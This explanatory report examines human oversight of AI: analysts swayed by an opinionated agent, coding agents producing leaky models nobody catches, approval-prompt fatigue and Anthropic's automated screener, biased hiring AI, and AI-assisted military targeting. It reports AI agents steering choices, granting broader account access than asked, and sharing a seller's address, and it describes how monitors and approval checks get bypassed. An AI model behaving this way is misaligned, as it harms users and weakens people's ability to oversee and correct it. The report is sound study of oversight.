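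If the agent did prevent serious mistakes, that is a strong reason to use it, but it also makes the agent's influence harder to notice. A reviewer who checks such an analysis for errors will find fewer of them and will have no reason to question the choice of measure, because that choice isn't an error.

The trial also used only one task, in a field new to the analysts. An agricultural economist might have had firmer views about yield per hectare. Nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years of experience in analysis. Research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, but a trial of 50 people could have detected only large effects of these traits. The researchers had also told the agent to argue for a side, and an agent without that instruction might push less hard for the options it favors.

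### Professionals who hand an agent an unfamiliar task

For *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, a smaller study from the same month, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at one technology company think aloud as they delegated a task to a coding agent. Five were data scientists, and the others were designers, product managers and software engineers. They had 30 minutes to build a prototype that would predict which employees were about to leave a company, a task taken from a real hiring test for data scientists.

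The data did not record who had left, as the instructions pointed out, so participants had to construct a substitute measure. Without other direction, the agent tended to build this measure from the same variables it then used to make predictions. For example, if it defines "likely to leave" as working long hours and rarely meeting one's manager, a model given people's hours and meetings will predict that label almost perfectly. Its accuracy of 90% or more does not measure how well it predicts who will actually leave.

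Fifteen participants submitted a trained model, and 11 of the models had this flaw. None of those 11 people noticed it, including four whom Ma and colleagues classed as experts based on a survey about their data science skills. Unlike the farm analysts' choices, this choice had a wrong answer, and most people still let the agent make it. Two participants asked their agents to check the work. Both ended up with complete notebooks (documents containing the code and results), but neither check exposed the flaw.

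Two of the researchers rated how much of the decision-making each participant had kept, from 1 (the agent acts alone) to 5 (full human involvement). Participants who kept more produced less complete notebooks (ρ = −0.59, where ρ is a rank correlation from −1 to 1) but understood their own models better (ρ = 0.73). One designer sent only two prompts, first pasting in the whole task and asking for a plan, then asking whether the prototype met all the requirements. The notebook was 100% complete, but the designer scored zero on questions about its contents.

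Participants had also rated themselves on the five-point scale before they started. The 12 novices rated their own involvement 1.08 points higher on average than the researchers later did. Seven overstated it and none understated it. The eight experts' self-ratings were close to the researchers' ratings on average. Part of the novices' gap may come from the question, which asked about their usual work rather than an unfamiliar task. But only four of the 20 participants changed their rating after the session, so doing the task did little to correct their self-assessments.

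Trust did not predict quality either. People who had been more comfortable delegating were more confident in the result at the end (ρ = 0.68), but their notebooks were no more complete or valid.

Expertise helped people understand their models but did not guarantee that they would. Experts scored 51% on the questions about their models and novices 22%, yet three of the eight experts scored zero. One of those three handed the work to three subordinate agents and ran out of time before looking at the output. Ma and colleagues also write that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is thin. Participants who understood their work scored 62% on validity and the rest 51%, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers present all their findings as hypotheses for larger studies, which is appropriate given that they studied 20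 people at one company.

Together with the farm trial, the study suggests that experience protects people mainly when they use it early. The experts who understood their models had explored the data and steered the method themselves. Those who planned to inspect the work at the end had little basis for judging it, because the decisions were hard to find in code they had not written. One data scientist described the problem as "friction" and said that going back into an analysis is much easier if you did the exploration yourself.

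### Asking first and arguing both sides

Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that agents ask for the user's view before giving their own, or give the strongest argument for each option. They also want the choices to be visible during the work, and organisations to decide which choices need independent judgement and allow time for them. The trial did not test any of these proposals, since it varied only which option the agent favoured.

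Asking first may not be enough. Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, and in the heart-sound trial, doctors who recorded a judgement first did no better than those who saw the AI's answer first. Asking would still create a useful record. If the analyst writes down "yield per unit of cost" before the agent responds, and the report uses yield per hectare, a manager can see that she changed her mind and ask why.

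Having the agent argue both sides addresses the problem more directly, because the analysts heard only one side. But the evidence on two-sided decision aids is mixed, and an agent that prefers one option may argue for it better even if no one intends it to.

The same experiment could test both ideas. Researchers would again assign the agent's opinions by coin toss. In one group the agent would state its opinion immediately, in the second it would ask for the analyst's view first, and in the third it would make the case for both options before stating a preference. If the remedies work, the flip rate should fall. With 50 analysts in each group, the experiment could reliably detect a fall from 72 points to about 50, assuming each analyst's four choices are independent.

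Turner, a data scientist, suggests giving the agent standing instructions to point out each choice and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently, which analysts can already do. Turner also wants to be able to say how the conclusions would change under the alternatives. An agent makes this easy. Four choices with two options each give 16 versions of the farm analysis, and the agent could run them all and report which ones clear the board's threshold. If 15 do, the choices hardly matter. If eight do and the result depends on whether productivity means yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost, the board can settle that question itself, since it knows whether its members are short of land or money. The analyst would still have to check that the agent had not left out a reasonable option.

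## Approval prompts in AI agents that act for the user

AI agents now send emails, make payments and delete databases. These actions are harder to undo than the farm analysts' work, which could have been rerun with a different measure. The usual safeguard is an approval prompt, where the agent stops before an action, describes it and waits for the user to approve or reject it. In Baum and Laux's terms this is a gate, because the action doesn't go ahead without the user's approval. But the user's judgement affects the outcome only if she reads the prompt and can recognise a dangerous action.

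### How an agent asks for permission

Claude Code, the coding agent from the farm trial, can read files freely in its manual mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that it stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Suppose it is about to run a project's tests. The prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command and four options, which Anthropic's documentation describes:

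- "Yes" runs the command once.
- "Yes, and don't ask again" runs it and saves a rule that allows similar commands in that project, including in future sessions.
- "Yes, and switch to auto mode" runs it and leaves later decisions to an automated screener.
- "No" stops the work, unless the user adds a reason, in which case the agent takes the reason into account and continues.

Users can also write their own rules to allow an action, forbid it or always require a prompt. If two rules conflict, the stricter one applies, so a developer can let the agent use a program freely but still require a prompt before the agent uses it to publish code.

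The "Don't ask again" option turns one approval into a rule for cases the user has not seen yet. Anthropic offers it only when the prompt can display everything the rule would allow. Even so, a user in the middle of a task may be thinking only about the current command and not the later ones the rule would allow.

In September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that keep working while the user is away. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, the user chooses what the agent may do alone, reviews its work and can pause it at any time. In the background, the agent reads connected apps using tools that cannot change anything. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, quotes OpenAI's example of a tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot detected this, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved.

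According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), every purchase through Dots requires a security check. In *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, Steele (2026) describes how the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The wallet then pays with a token in place of the card number and keeps a record. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that Meta's rival agent, Muse, also needs a separate approval for each purchase, even if the user has already connected the store and saved a card.

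A fingerprint is good evidence of who approved a purchase, but it does not show that they compared the basket with what they had asked for. Still, most people buy things rarely enough to check each purchase, whereas a coding agent can produce hundreds of approval prompts a day.

### How often users approve and interrupt

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic thinks this suggests that many people click without reading. The rate alone is weak evidence for that, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if only one in 1,000 was harmful. Users also reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, which Anthropic takes as a sign of closer scrutiny. Some of those rejections are probably ordinary editing, since users have to reject a plan before they can change it.

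In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

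The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, and people may guard their own files better. But even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands at work, they would still miss nearly 60% of them. The decline over a session is less certain. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who saw the prompt late may have included more people who click quickly. Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers rejected safe commands, so the experiment can't show whether they failed to recognize danger or were reluctant to reject commands.

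Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have chosen "don't ask again" for commands or used a mode that skips permission checks, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, found that automatic approval becomes more common with experience. New users let the agent approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%, according to Blockchain News.

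Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work that follows one message from the user.) Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* presents this as people letting the agent proceed and stepping in when something looks unusual. If so, they have switched from approving actions in advance to interrupting when needed, and may be overseeing the agent no less than before.

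This is plausible, but the rise in interruptions has a simpler possible cause. Users who have turned off the prompts can no longer stop the agent by answering "no", so they have to interrupt it. The figures also don't show whether users interrupted the right turns. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but jc-aiwiki reports that the longest 0.1% now last more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

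Interviews give some idea of what experienced users do instead. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits before starting the agent, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result afterwards. Because agent-written code is hard to review, some treated passing the tests as a guarantee that it was correct. The researchers conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

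### The cost of reading every prompt

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and a user needs ten seconds to read each one properly:

1,000 prompts × 10 seconds = 10,000 seconds ≈ 2.8 hours

She spends 2.8 hours for each harmful action she could catch. If careful reading catches only half of them, she spends 5.6 hours for each one she catches. That time is well spent if the action would have deleted a company's customer records, but not if it would have overwritten a file she could restore in a minute.

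At 100 prompts a day, the user would spend about 17 minutes reading them daily and see a harmful one once every two working weeks. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week in the tool, so reading prompts would take about 7% of that time. The prompts would also interrupt her work 500 times a week.

If she approves each prompt after one second instead, 1,000 prompts take her 17 minutes, and she gives the right answer 999 times. She may not learn of the one mistake for weeks, so nothing corrects the habit. Each careful reading that turns up nothing gives her another reason to skip the next. The rarity of prompts she should reject makes this worse, as rarity does for airport screeners. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue: people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

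Telling users to be more careful is therefore unlikely to work for long. Users who approve prompts without reading them carefully are responding sensibly to most of the prompts they see. A company that sends them hundreds of prompts also makes them responsible for any they should have rejected but approved.

### Whether overseeing an agent weakens the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising an agent weakens the abilities needed to supervise it. The user has to get her own task done while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe and correct. To judge a step, she needs to keep track of the plan, the tools the agent has used and what might follow. There is more text than she has time to read, so she relies on quick signs of quality, such as a fluent explanation. She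 also gets less practice as the agent does more of the work, as Bainbridge warned about earlier automation.

They add that users' approvals may also change the agent, because companies use them to evaluate and train agents. If tired users approve confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, training may reward the agent for producing more of them, which makes careless approval easier. Even if no developer intends it, this happens whenever a company treats an approval as proof that someone checked the work.

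Mitchell and colleagues have better evidence for fatigue than for lasting loss of ability. If Anthropic's testers did catch less as the session went on, a break might have restored their attention. A lasting loss would mean that they could no longer recognise a dangerous command even when rested, and no study has tested this with agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers' own accounts and an experiment that linked writing essays with a language model to reduced brain connectivity, but neither source measures the ability to supervise an agent. In medicine, evidence of skill loss is mixed. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, which they call "potential".

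Several of the proposed remedies are for developers. An agent could have users record their own view before it recommends anything, or ask them at important moments what assumption their approval depends on. It could also offer a choice between alternatives instead of a single action to accept or reject. Developers could require approval only for actions that need human judgement, have software check the rest, and group related actions so that users can review them together.

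Employers would have to organise the work differently. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI. Reviewers should know the work, should not benefit from approving it and should not have output targets that discourage careful reading. Employers could also monitor reviewers, for instance by checking whether reviews get quicker while the approval rate stays the same, or by planting errors and giving anyone who misses one a break or more training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that a measure can become less useful once people are judged by it.

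They want organisations to combine these measures, but nobody has yet shown that the combination works for agents. Some of the measures also conflict. Answering a question that makes the user think takes effort, so adding one to each of 100 prompts a day would increase the fatigue it is meant to prevent. Such questions make sense only if prompts become much rarer. Recording a judgement first did not help the doctors in the heart-sound trial. The employers' measures are of little use to someone with a dot at home, who has no manager to schedule breaks and no colleague to take the next shift.

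Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine leaves the user to act on what she finds, while an agent requires her to authorise actions as it works, and that agents are changing too fast for her to adapt. They also argue that better explanations and logs would not be enough, because these help only people who still have the attention to use them.

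The remaining objection to human oversight is that better-aligned agents will make it unnecessary. Supporters of oversight reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents. But an alternative to approval prompts only has to be safer than a person who misses most dangerous commands, not perfect.

### Ways to ask less often

An agent can ask the user to approve a plan instead of each step. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan, but can't edit the code until the user accepts the plan. The user can let the agent carry it out alone, approve each edit, or send the plan back with changes. Approving a plan can replace dozens of decisions with one, made early enough to change the direction of the work. But a plan to "clean up old files" can look harmless because the agent hasn't yet decided which files are old. Mitchell and colleagues note that experienced developers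 tend to trust the agent to follow its plan, which makes them less likely to notice when it doesn't.

An agent may not need to ask before taking an action that is easy to undo. Claude Code has a mode in which it edits project files without asking, and the user reviews the changes later. This suits code with saved earlier versions, but not email, which the recipient may already have read by the time the user wants to undo it. The user also has to notice a mistake to undo it, so this approach works best where mistakes are easy to see.

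That leaves actions that are risky or irreversible. Futurism reported that OpenAI's earlier agent, Operator, was supposed to ask before "any significant action", such as submitting an order or sending an email. Suppose a filter picks out the riskiest 20 of every 1,000 actions, and these include 90% of the harmful ones. Reading 20 prompts takes 200 seconds, so the user now spends about 3.7 minutes for each harmful action she could catch, instead of 2.8 hours. The other 10% of harmful actions go ahead without her review. If she used to catch 13.6% of all harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, she needs to catch 15% of those the filter shows her to do as well as before.

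Developers argue for fewer approval prompts. But it is hard to build a filter that decides which actions need one, because the same command can be harmless in a scratch folder and disastrous on a company's live database.

Spending limits are simpler to define. OpenAI expects users eventually to approve purchases in advance by setting an amount, a category of goods or a period of time. A limit of $50 per purchase with no overall total would still allow ten mistaken purchases to cost $500. A limit caps the loss but doesn't improve the agent's choice of purchases. It also doesn't prevent harms that don't involve spending. For example, Muse gave a Facebook Marketplace buyer the seller's address and arranged a pickup without the seller noticing, though Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, writes that he may have authorised this earlier.

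Anthropic has gone furthest with automated screening. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans have started in auto mode, where a second AI model reviews the agent's actions before they run. By default, it blocks actions such as mass deleting cloud storage, changing live systems and sending sensitive data outside the project. After a block, the agent tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked the agent for read-only access to billing, and the reviewing model stopped the agent from granting full administrative control of the account.

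In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the screener blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89.0%. The testers caught six of the 116 it let through. If Anthropic had kept both checks, it would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, so the human check added almost nothing. The testers also caught a smaller share of the commands the screener missed (5%) than of those it blocked (15%), which suggests that the screener and the testers tend to miss the same commands.

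Results from real use also favor auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These results are harder to interpret because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic also benefits commercially if customers let its agents run longer. According to Anthropic's engineering post on auto mode, the screener wrongly blocks about 0.4% of safe actions in real use. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

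None of this establishes that people read more carefully when they see fewer prompts. The higher rejection rate for plans and the decline over the testers' sessions are consistent with it, but each has other possible explanations. Fewer prompts could even make people less careful, if they assume the screener has already dealt with anything dangerous. A company could test this by randomly assigning testers to see either 5 or 100 prompts before a dangerous one, with and without a screener. If the true catch rates were 17% and 5%, a little over 100 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. The test should also include safe actions that look alarming, in case people reject every rare prompt.

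## Recruiters and loan officers reviewing biased AI recommendations

Discrimination is hard to see in a single decision, because rejecting one applicant can be reasonable even if the software rejects too many people like her. A command that deletes a live database is easier for a careful user to recognise from the prompt, because it is dangerous in itself. Employers and lenders still rely on human review to prevent discrimination. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI in hiring said they did not reject applicants without human review.

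### A fair AI and a discriminatory one

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. The researchers recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from human resources and half from banking.

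The applicants were 528 members of the public who had completed two tasks. In one, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In the other, they received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. They were shown each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and bankers earned more if the borrower had repaid more.

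About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "generic" AI, which was trained on all six characteristics and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest had a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality. The researchers told people which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two AIs to the same small extent. Even when the AI graded one applicant far above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The warning did not make them follow the generic AI any less than the fair one. Afterwards, they rated the two AIs as equally fair.

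Even this weak influence affected who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and, according to the 2024 paper, became a preference for men with the generic AI. The summary of the longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), gives the same result, but its results chapter describes a weaker preference for women overall and a reversal only among male professionals. Both versions report that the generic AI shifted choices away from Italians.

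The professionals' own biases also affected the results. Before the task, Germans tended to say they preferred German applicants, and Italians preferred Italians. These stated preferences predicted people's choices about as strongly with either AI as without one. Nationality therefore still influenced decisions when the AI ignored it, and Germans with the fair AI remained biased against Italians. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a similar problem in sentencing. In a study by Stevenson and Doleac, race was one of the factors that predicted when judges would depart from an algorithm's advice.

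Reviewers may also have a financial reason to follow a discriminatory AI. Bankers with the generic AI got back an average of 110 units per loan, and would have got back 120 if they had always followed it. Those with the fair AI would have got back 115 by always following theirs. These figures probably overstate both AIs' performance, because the researchers had trained them on the same applicants. In follow-up interviews, the 13 participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

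### How closely people copied a biased AI

Later work found a much stronger influence. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 Americans recruited online to screen résumés for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were equally well qualified, and the fifth was unqualified. Of the four, two were white and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. Names and student societies indicated each candidate's race.

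Everyone first chose without AI, then saw simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias matched the rates at which three real language models had favoured white candidates, or reversed them. After exclusions, the researchers analysed 1,526 decisions. Because participants had to pick three people, a valid choice always included more candidates from one group than from the other. The results for high-status jobs were:

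| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants chose more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | Favoured neither group | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Only the other group | 0% | 9% |

The direction of the bias was random, so the flip rate under severe bias was 90% − 9%, or 81 percentage points. The participants had shown no preference for either group when they worked alone, so the bias in their later choices came from the AI.

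Wilson, the lead author, told the University of Washington that people accepted the AI's biases unless they were obvious. The figures are weak evidence that people resisted obvious bias. If participants had followed any recommendation at the same rate as in the severe condition, they would have chosen more white candidates about 69% of the time under moderate bias (0.74 × 0.90 + 0.26 × 0.09). The groups, with at most about 130 people each, were too small to distinguish that from the 75% observed. Participants may have occasionally departed from the AI's recommendations regardless of its bias.

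Before screening résumés, half of the participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair racial groups with high or low status. Some companies use similar tests in bias training. Participants who took the test first were about 13% more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs, and the university's article suggests that companies might add such tests to their hiring training. But the individual comparisons were not statistically significant, and Wilson and colleagues did not report that the test reduced the AI's influence. The test may have slightly changed people's own stereotypes while leaving them just as likely to follow the software.

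A low opinion of the AI did not reliably protect people from its bias either. Participants who called its recommendations poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when it recommended only non-white candidates.

Several differences could explain why these participants followed the AI so much more than the European professionals did. The résumés were equally good, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a weaker candidate, and they had little else to go on. Most were not recruiters, and nobody had warned them that the AI might discriminate. No experiment has separated these explanations. If the equal quality of the résumés matters most, a biased AI will have the greatest influence on decisions about borderline applicants, where a reviewer has no strong reason to disagree.

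### Recruiters on a real job site

Evidence from real recruitment is more encouraging. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Software recommended 100 candidates for each vacancy. Recruiters could check or skip this list before searching the CV database themselves, and they contacted about 23 people per vacancy.

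Kaya and Bogers compared the rates at which women and men in the database were selected:

selection ratio = share of women selected / share of men selected

A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and a rule of thumb based on US guidelines treats a ratio below 0.8 as unacceptable. On vacancies where recruiters checked the list, the ratio was 0.71 for the AI's top recommendations and 0.79 for the people recruiters contacted from the list. It was 0.85 once recruiters had added candidates from their own searches. For recruiters who skipped the list, it was 0.81.

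Human review therefore reduced the imbalance but did not remove it. The rise from 0.71 to 0.79 is the most convincing evidence, because it compares the AI and the recruiters on the same vacancies. Recruiters chose when to use the list, so the difference between 0.85 and 0.81 may come from the kinds of job involved. A ratio below 1 also does not prove discrimination here, because it includes everyone in the database regardless of occupation.

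The way Jobindex organises the work may have helped. Its search results hide candidates' names, photos and gender. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the AI learned its bias from an earlier period when recruiters could see names and photos. The recruiters also put together their own shortlists instead of approving or rejecting a verdict on each person, so their judgement could affect the result more.

### Trying to make reviewers check more

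An employer could also try to make reviewers examine recommendations more closely. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested three ways of doing this with 93 people, 90% of them students. Participants used an AI dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two management jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it did not recognise. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' profiles.

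The researchers recorded time, clicks and pages visited, and counted how many of the five most suitable applicants each person chose.

- **A warning about errors** told people that similar systems made mistakes and that they should check all relevant information. For the first job, they opened an average of 15 detailed pages, compared with 8 in the control group. For the second, they spent longer reading applicants' answers to a chatbot. They did not choose significantly more suitable applicants for either job.
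- **A notice about responsibility** cited European data protection law and told people that they would have to explain their decisions. It had no significant effect on checking or on choices.
- **Separate scores** for education, abilities and personality replaced a single percentage. People spent longer on the opening screen, but they did not examine the profiles more or choose better applicants.

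Kupfer and colleagues recommend warnings and less condensed scores to improve decisions, but these results don't establish that either would help. People who checked more tended to choose better, but they may have been more careful or capable to begin with. However, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit, because each instruction group had only about 30 people and the control group already chose more than four of the five suitable applicants on average.

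People who received the warning rated their own decisions more highly than the control group did, but did not choose detectably better. An employer might not want this effect. All the errors in this experiment were also visible in a single applicant's profile, which is often not true of discrimination.

### Why single cases hide discrimination

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply to a large employer that asks for three years of experience. In each group, 80 people clearly qualify, 40 clearly do not, and 80 are borderline, with two years of experience and good references. The software treats the clear cases correctly but rejects 24 of the borderline men and 56 of the borderline women.

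| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly qualified, all accepted | 80 | 80 |
| Borderline, accepted | 56 | 24 |
| Borderline, rejected | 24 | 56 |
| Clearly unqualified, all rejected | 40 | 40 |
| Rejection rate | 32% | 48% |

A recruiter who reviews the rejections will find a genuine reason for every one, because each rejected applicant lacks something the employer asked for. The acceptances also look defensible, since two years of experience and a good reference may be enough. She could read all 400 files carefully, agree with the software every time and not notice that it was more than twice as likely to reject a borderline woman as a borderline man.

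To notice the bias, the reviewer would need to compare each rejected woman with similar men whom the software accepted. *On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) points out that such contrast cases are often unavailable. Even with them, she could not tell which women the software had discriminated against. If it had treated borderline applicants equally and rejected the same number overall, it would have rejected 40 of these women instead of 56, but the files don't show which 16 were the extra rejections.

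Keeping a personal tally would not help much. If eight recruiters share the work equally, each handles 25 men and 25 women, and sees about 8 men and 12 women rejected. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about three times in ten even if the software treated both groups alike. Across all 400 applicants, 64 men and 96 women are rejected, a gap that would arise by chance less than once in 500.

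Reviewers also can't rely on a sense that something looks unfair. Jakob and colleagues taught people a rule for awarding pay rises, then asked them to flag decisions that might be biased. People saw more discrimination when a decision fitted the familiar pattern, such as a woman being refused a rise, and when it harmed someone. In signal detection terms, these features mainly made people readier to report discrimination, with little or no improvement in how well they recognised it. People were also less inclined to question undeserved rises than undeserved refusals. The recruiter could likewise fail to question the acceptance of the 56 borderline men, because it harms nobody she can see.

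### A decision point over totals

A manager who sees the totals can find a disparity that the recruiters miss. The software accepts 52% of women and 68% of men, a ratio of 0.76. Drawing on a Joint Research Centre experiment, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) similarly calls for continuous monitoring of AI-assisted outcomes, as part of a wider system of oversight that does not depend on individual reviewers alone.

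The manager should see both acceptances and rejections. *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination* (Hsee and Li, 2022) found that people judge the same decisions differently depending on whether they see the acceptances or the rejections, because they overlook what one implies about the other. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and the employer interviews 70 men and 30 women. The 930 men and 970 women it rejects look like an even split, but a man is more than twice as likely to get an interview.

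The manager also needs separate totals for the AI's recommendations and the final decisions. If the AI recommends men and women at equal rates but the employer accepts them at different rates, the reviewers' overrides have introduced the gap. If the gap is already in the recommendations and hardly changes in the final decisions, human review is not correcting it. Overall totals can still mislead, because one group may have more relevant experience, or opposite biases in two departments may cancel out, so she should compare applicants with similar qualifications for similar jobs.

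This requires information about applicants' gender or ethnicity. An employer may have good reasons to hide that information from recruiters, and can do so by giving it only to the people who monitor the totals. Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021, so Kaya and Bogers had to infer many people's gender from their first names. Inferring gender this way works fairly well in Denmark, but the method would be much less reliable for characteristics that names do not reveal.

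The manager must also have the power to change the system. She should be able to suspend the recommendations, have the software corrected and reopen past decisions. If she can only write a report, the software will go on rejecting borderline women at the same rate. Telling recruiters to override it until the rates match would be a poor substitute, because they wouldn't know which women the software had treated unfairly. In this example, the employer could decide whether two years of experience and a good reference are enough, then apply that rule to every borderline applicant, including the 56 women already rejected.

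Recruiters and loan officers should still review individual cases, because totals across applicants won't show that the software misread one person's degree or overlooked a new payslip. An employer that hires ten people a year will also have too few applicants for its totals to show much about bias. It could ask the supplier to combine results from many customers, or submit the same CVs under men's and women's names and compare the recommendations. Swapping names won't detect bias triggered by other details, such as a career break.

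## Military officers approving targets proposed by AI

A commander can't undo a missile strike, so people have to catch a wrong target before someone approves the attack. Armed forces increasingly choose targets with decision support systems that combine intelligence from many sources and propose places to strike. The United States used one, the Maven Smart System, in the war on Iran that it began with Israel on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped US and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One strike that day hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab and killed about 120 children.

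### From sensor data to an approved strike

Palantir, an American software company, makes Maven. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) describes it as a platform that analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. Maven can also rank targets and help officers work out the fuel and munitions for each attack, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Planning that once took hours or days now takes minutes.

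At the time, Maven also used Anthropic's language model, Claude, to scan and summarise documents. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not create targets directly but worked with Maven to identify "points of interest". However, The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

A missile launcher that has just moved may leave officers only a short time to decide. A fixed site such as a naval base usually has a file going back years, and people have several chances to correct it:

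1. An analyst enters the site in the target database and records what it is. Later analysts are supposed to keep the entry up to date.
2. Military lawyers examine the target list. Staff can also request vetting, an optional check on whether the underlying intelligence is accurate.
3. A senior officer approves adding the site to the strike list.
4. In the 24 to 48 hours before the attack, reviewers look at the target again. If something seems odd, they can have software compare old and new satellite images.
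5. A commander decides whether to strike.

Each of these is a decision point, but the later ones depend heavily on the first. As Albergotti points out, reviewers who don't compare current satellite images with older ones have little reason to doubt that a site listed as military is still in military use.

### The school in Minab

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and a Revolutionary Guard base sharing a compound, and images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and flagged them in an intelligence tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but the database still listed it as part of a naval facility.

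According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the targeting platform contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that senior officers ignored them for "expediency". A Chinese account of the same CNN report, 袁's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), adds that Pentagon leaders were pressing subordinates to supply targets quickly, so analysts updated the most threatening ones first, such as missile launchers and aircraft. When the war began, some lower-priority entries still relied on ten-year-old information.

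O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. US officials have told reporters that American forces carried out the strike, but the Pentagon had not published the findings of its investigation when O'Connor's article appeared on 26 November. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported that in May the head of US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, said the investigation was "coming to an end". Two months later, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) reported that the investigation had sat with a military command for months while leaders held off on ordering a standard intelligence review. Most of what is publicly known about the decision therefore comes from anonymous officials, some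 of whom may want to shift blame to the software or to their superiors.

### Whether the software was to blame

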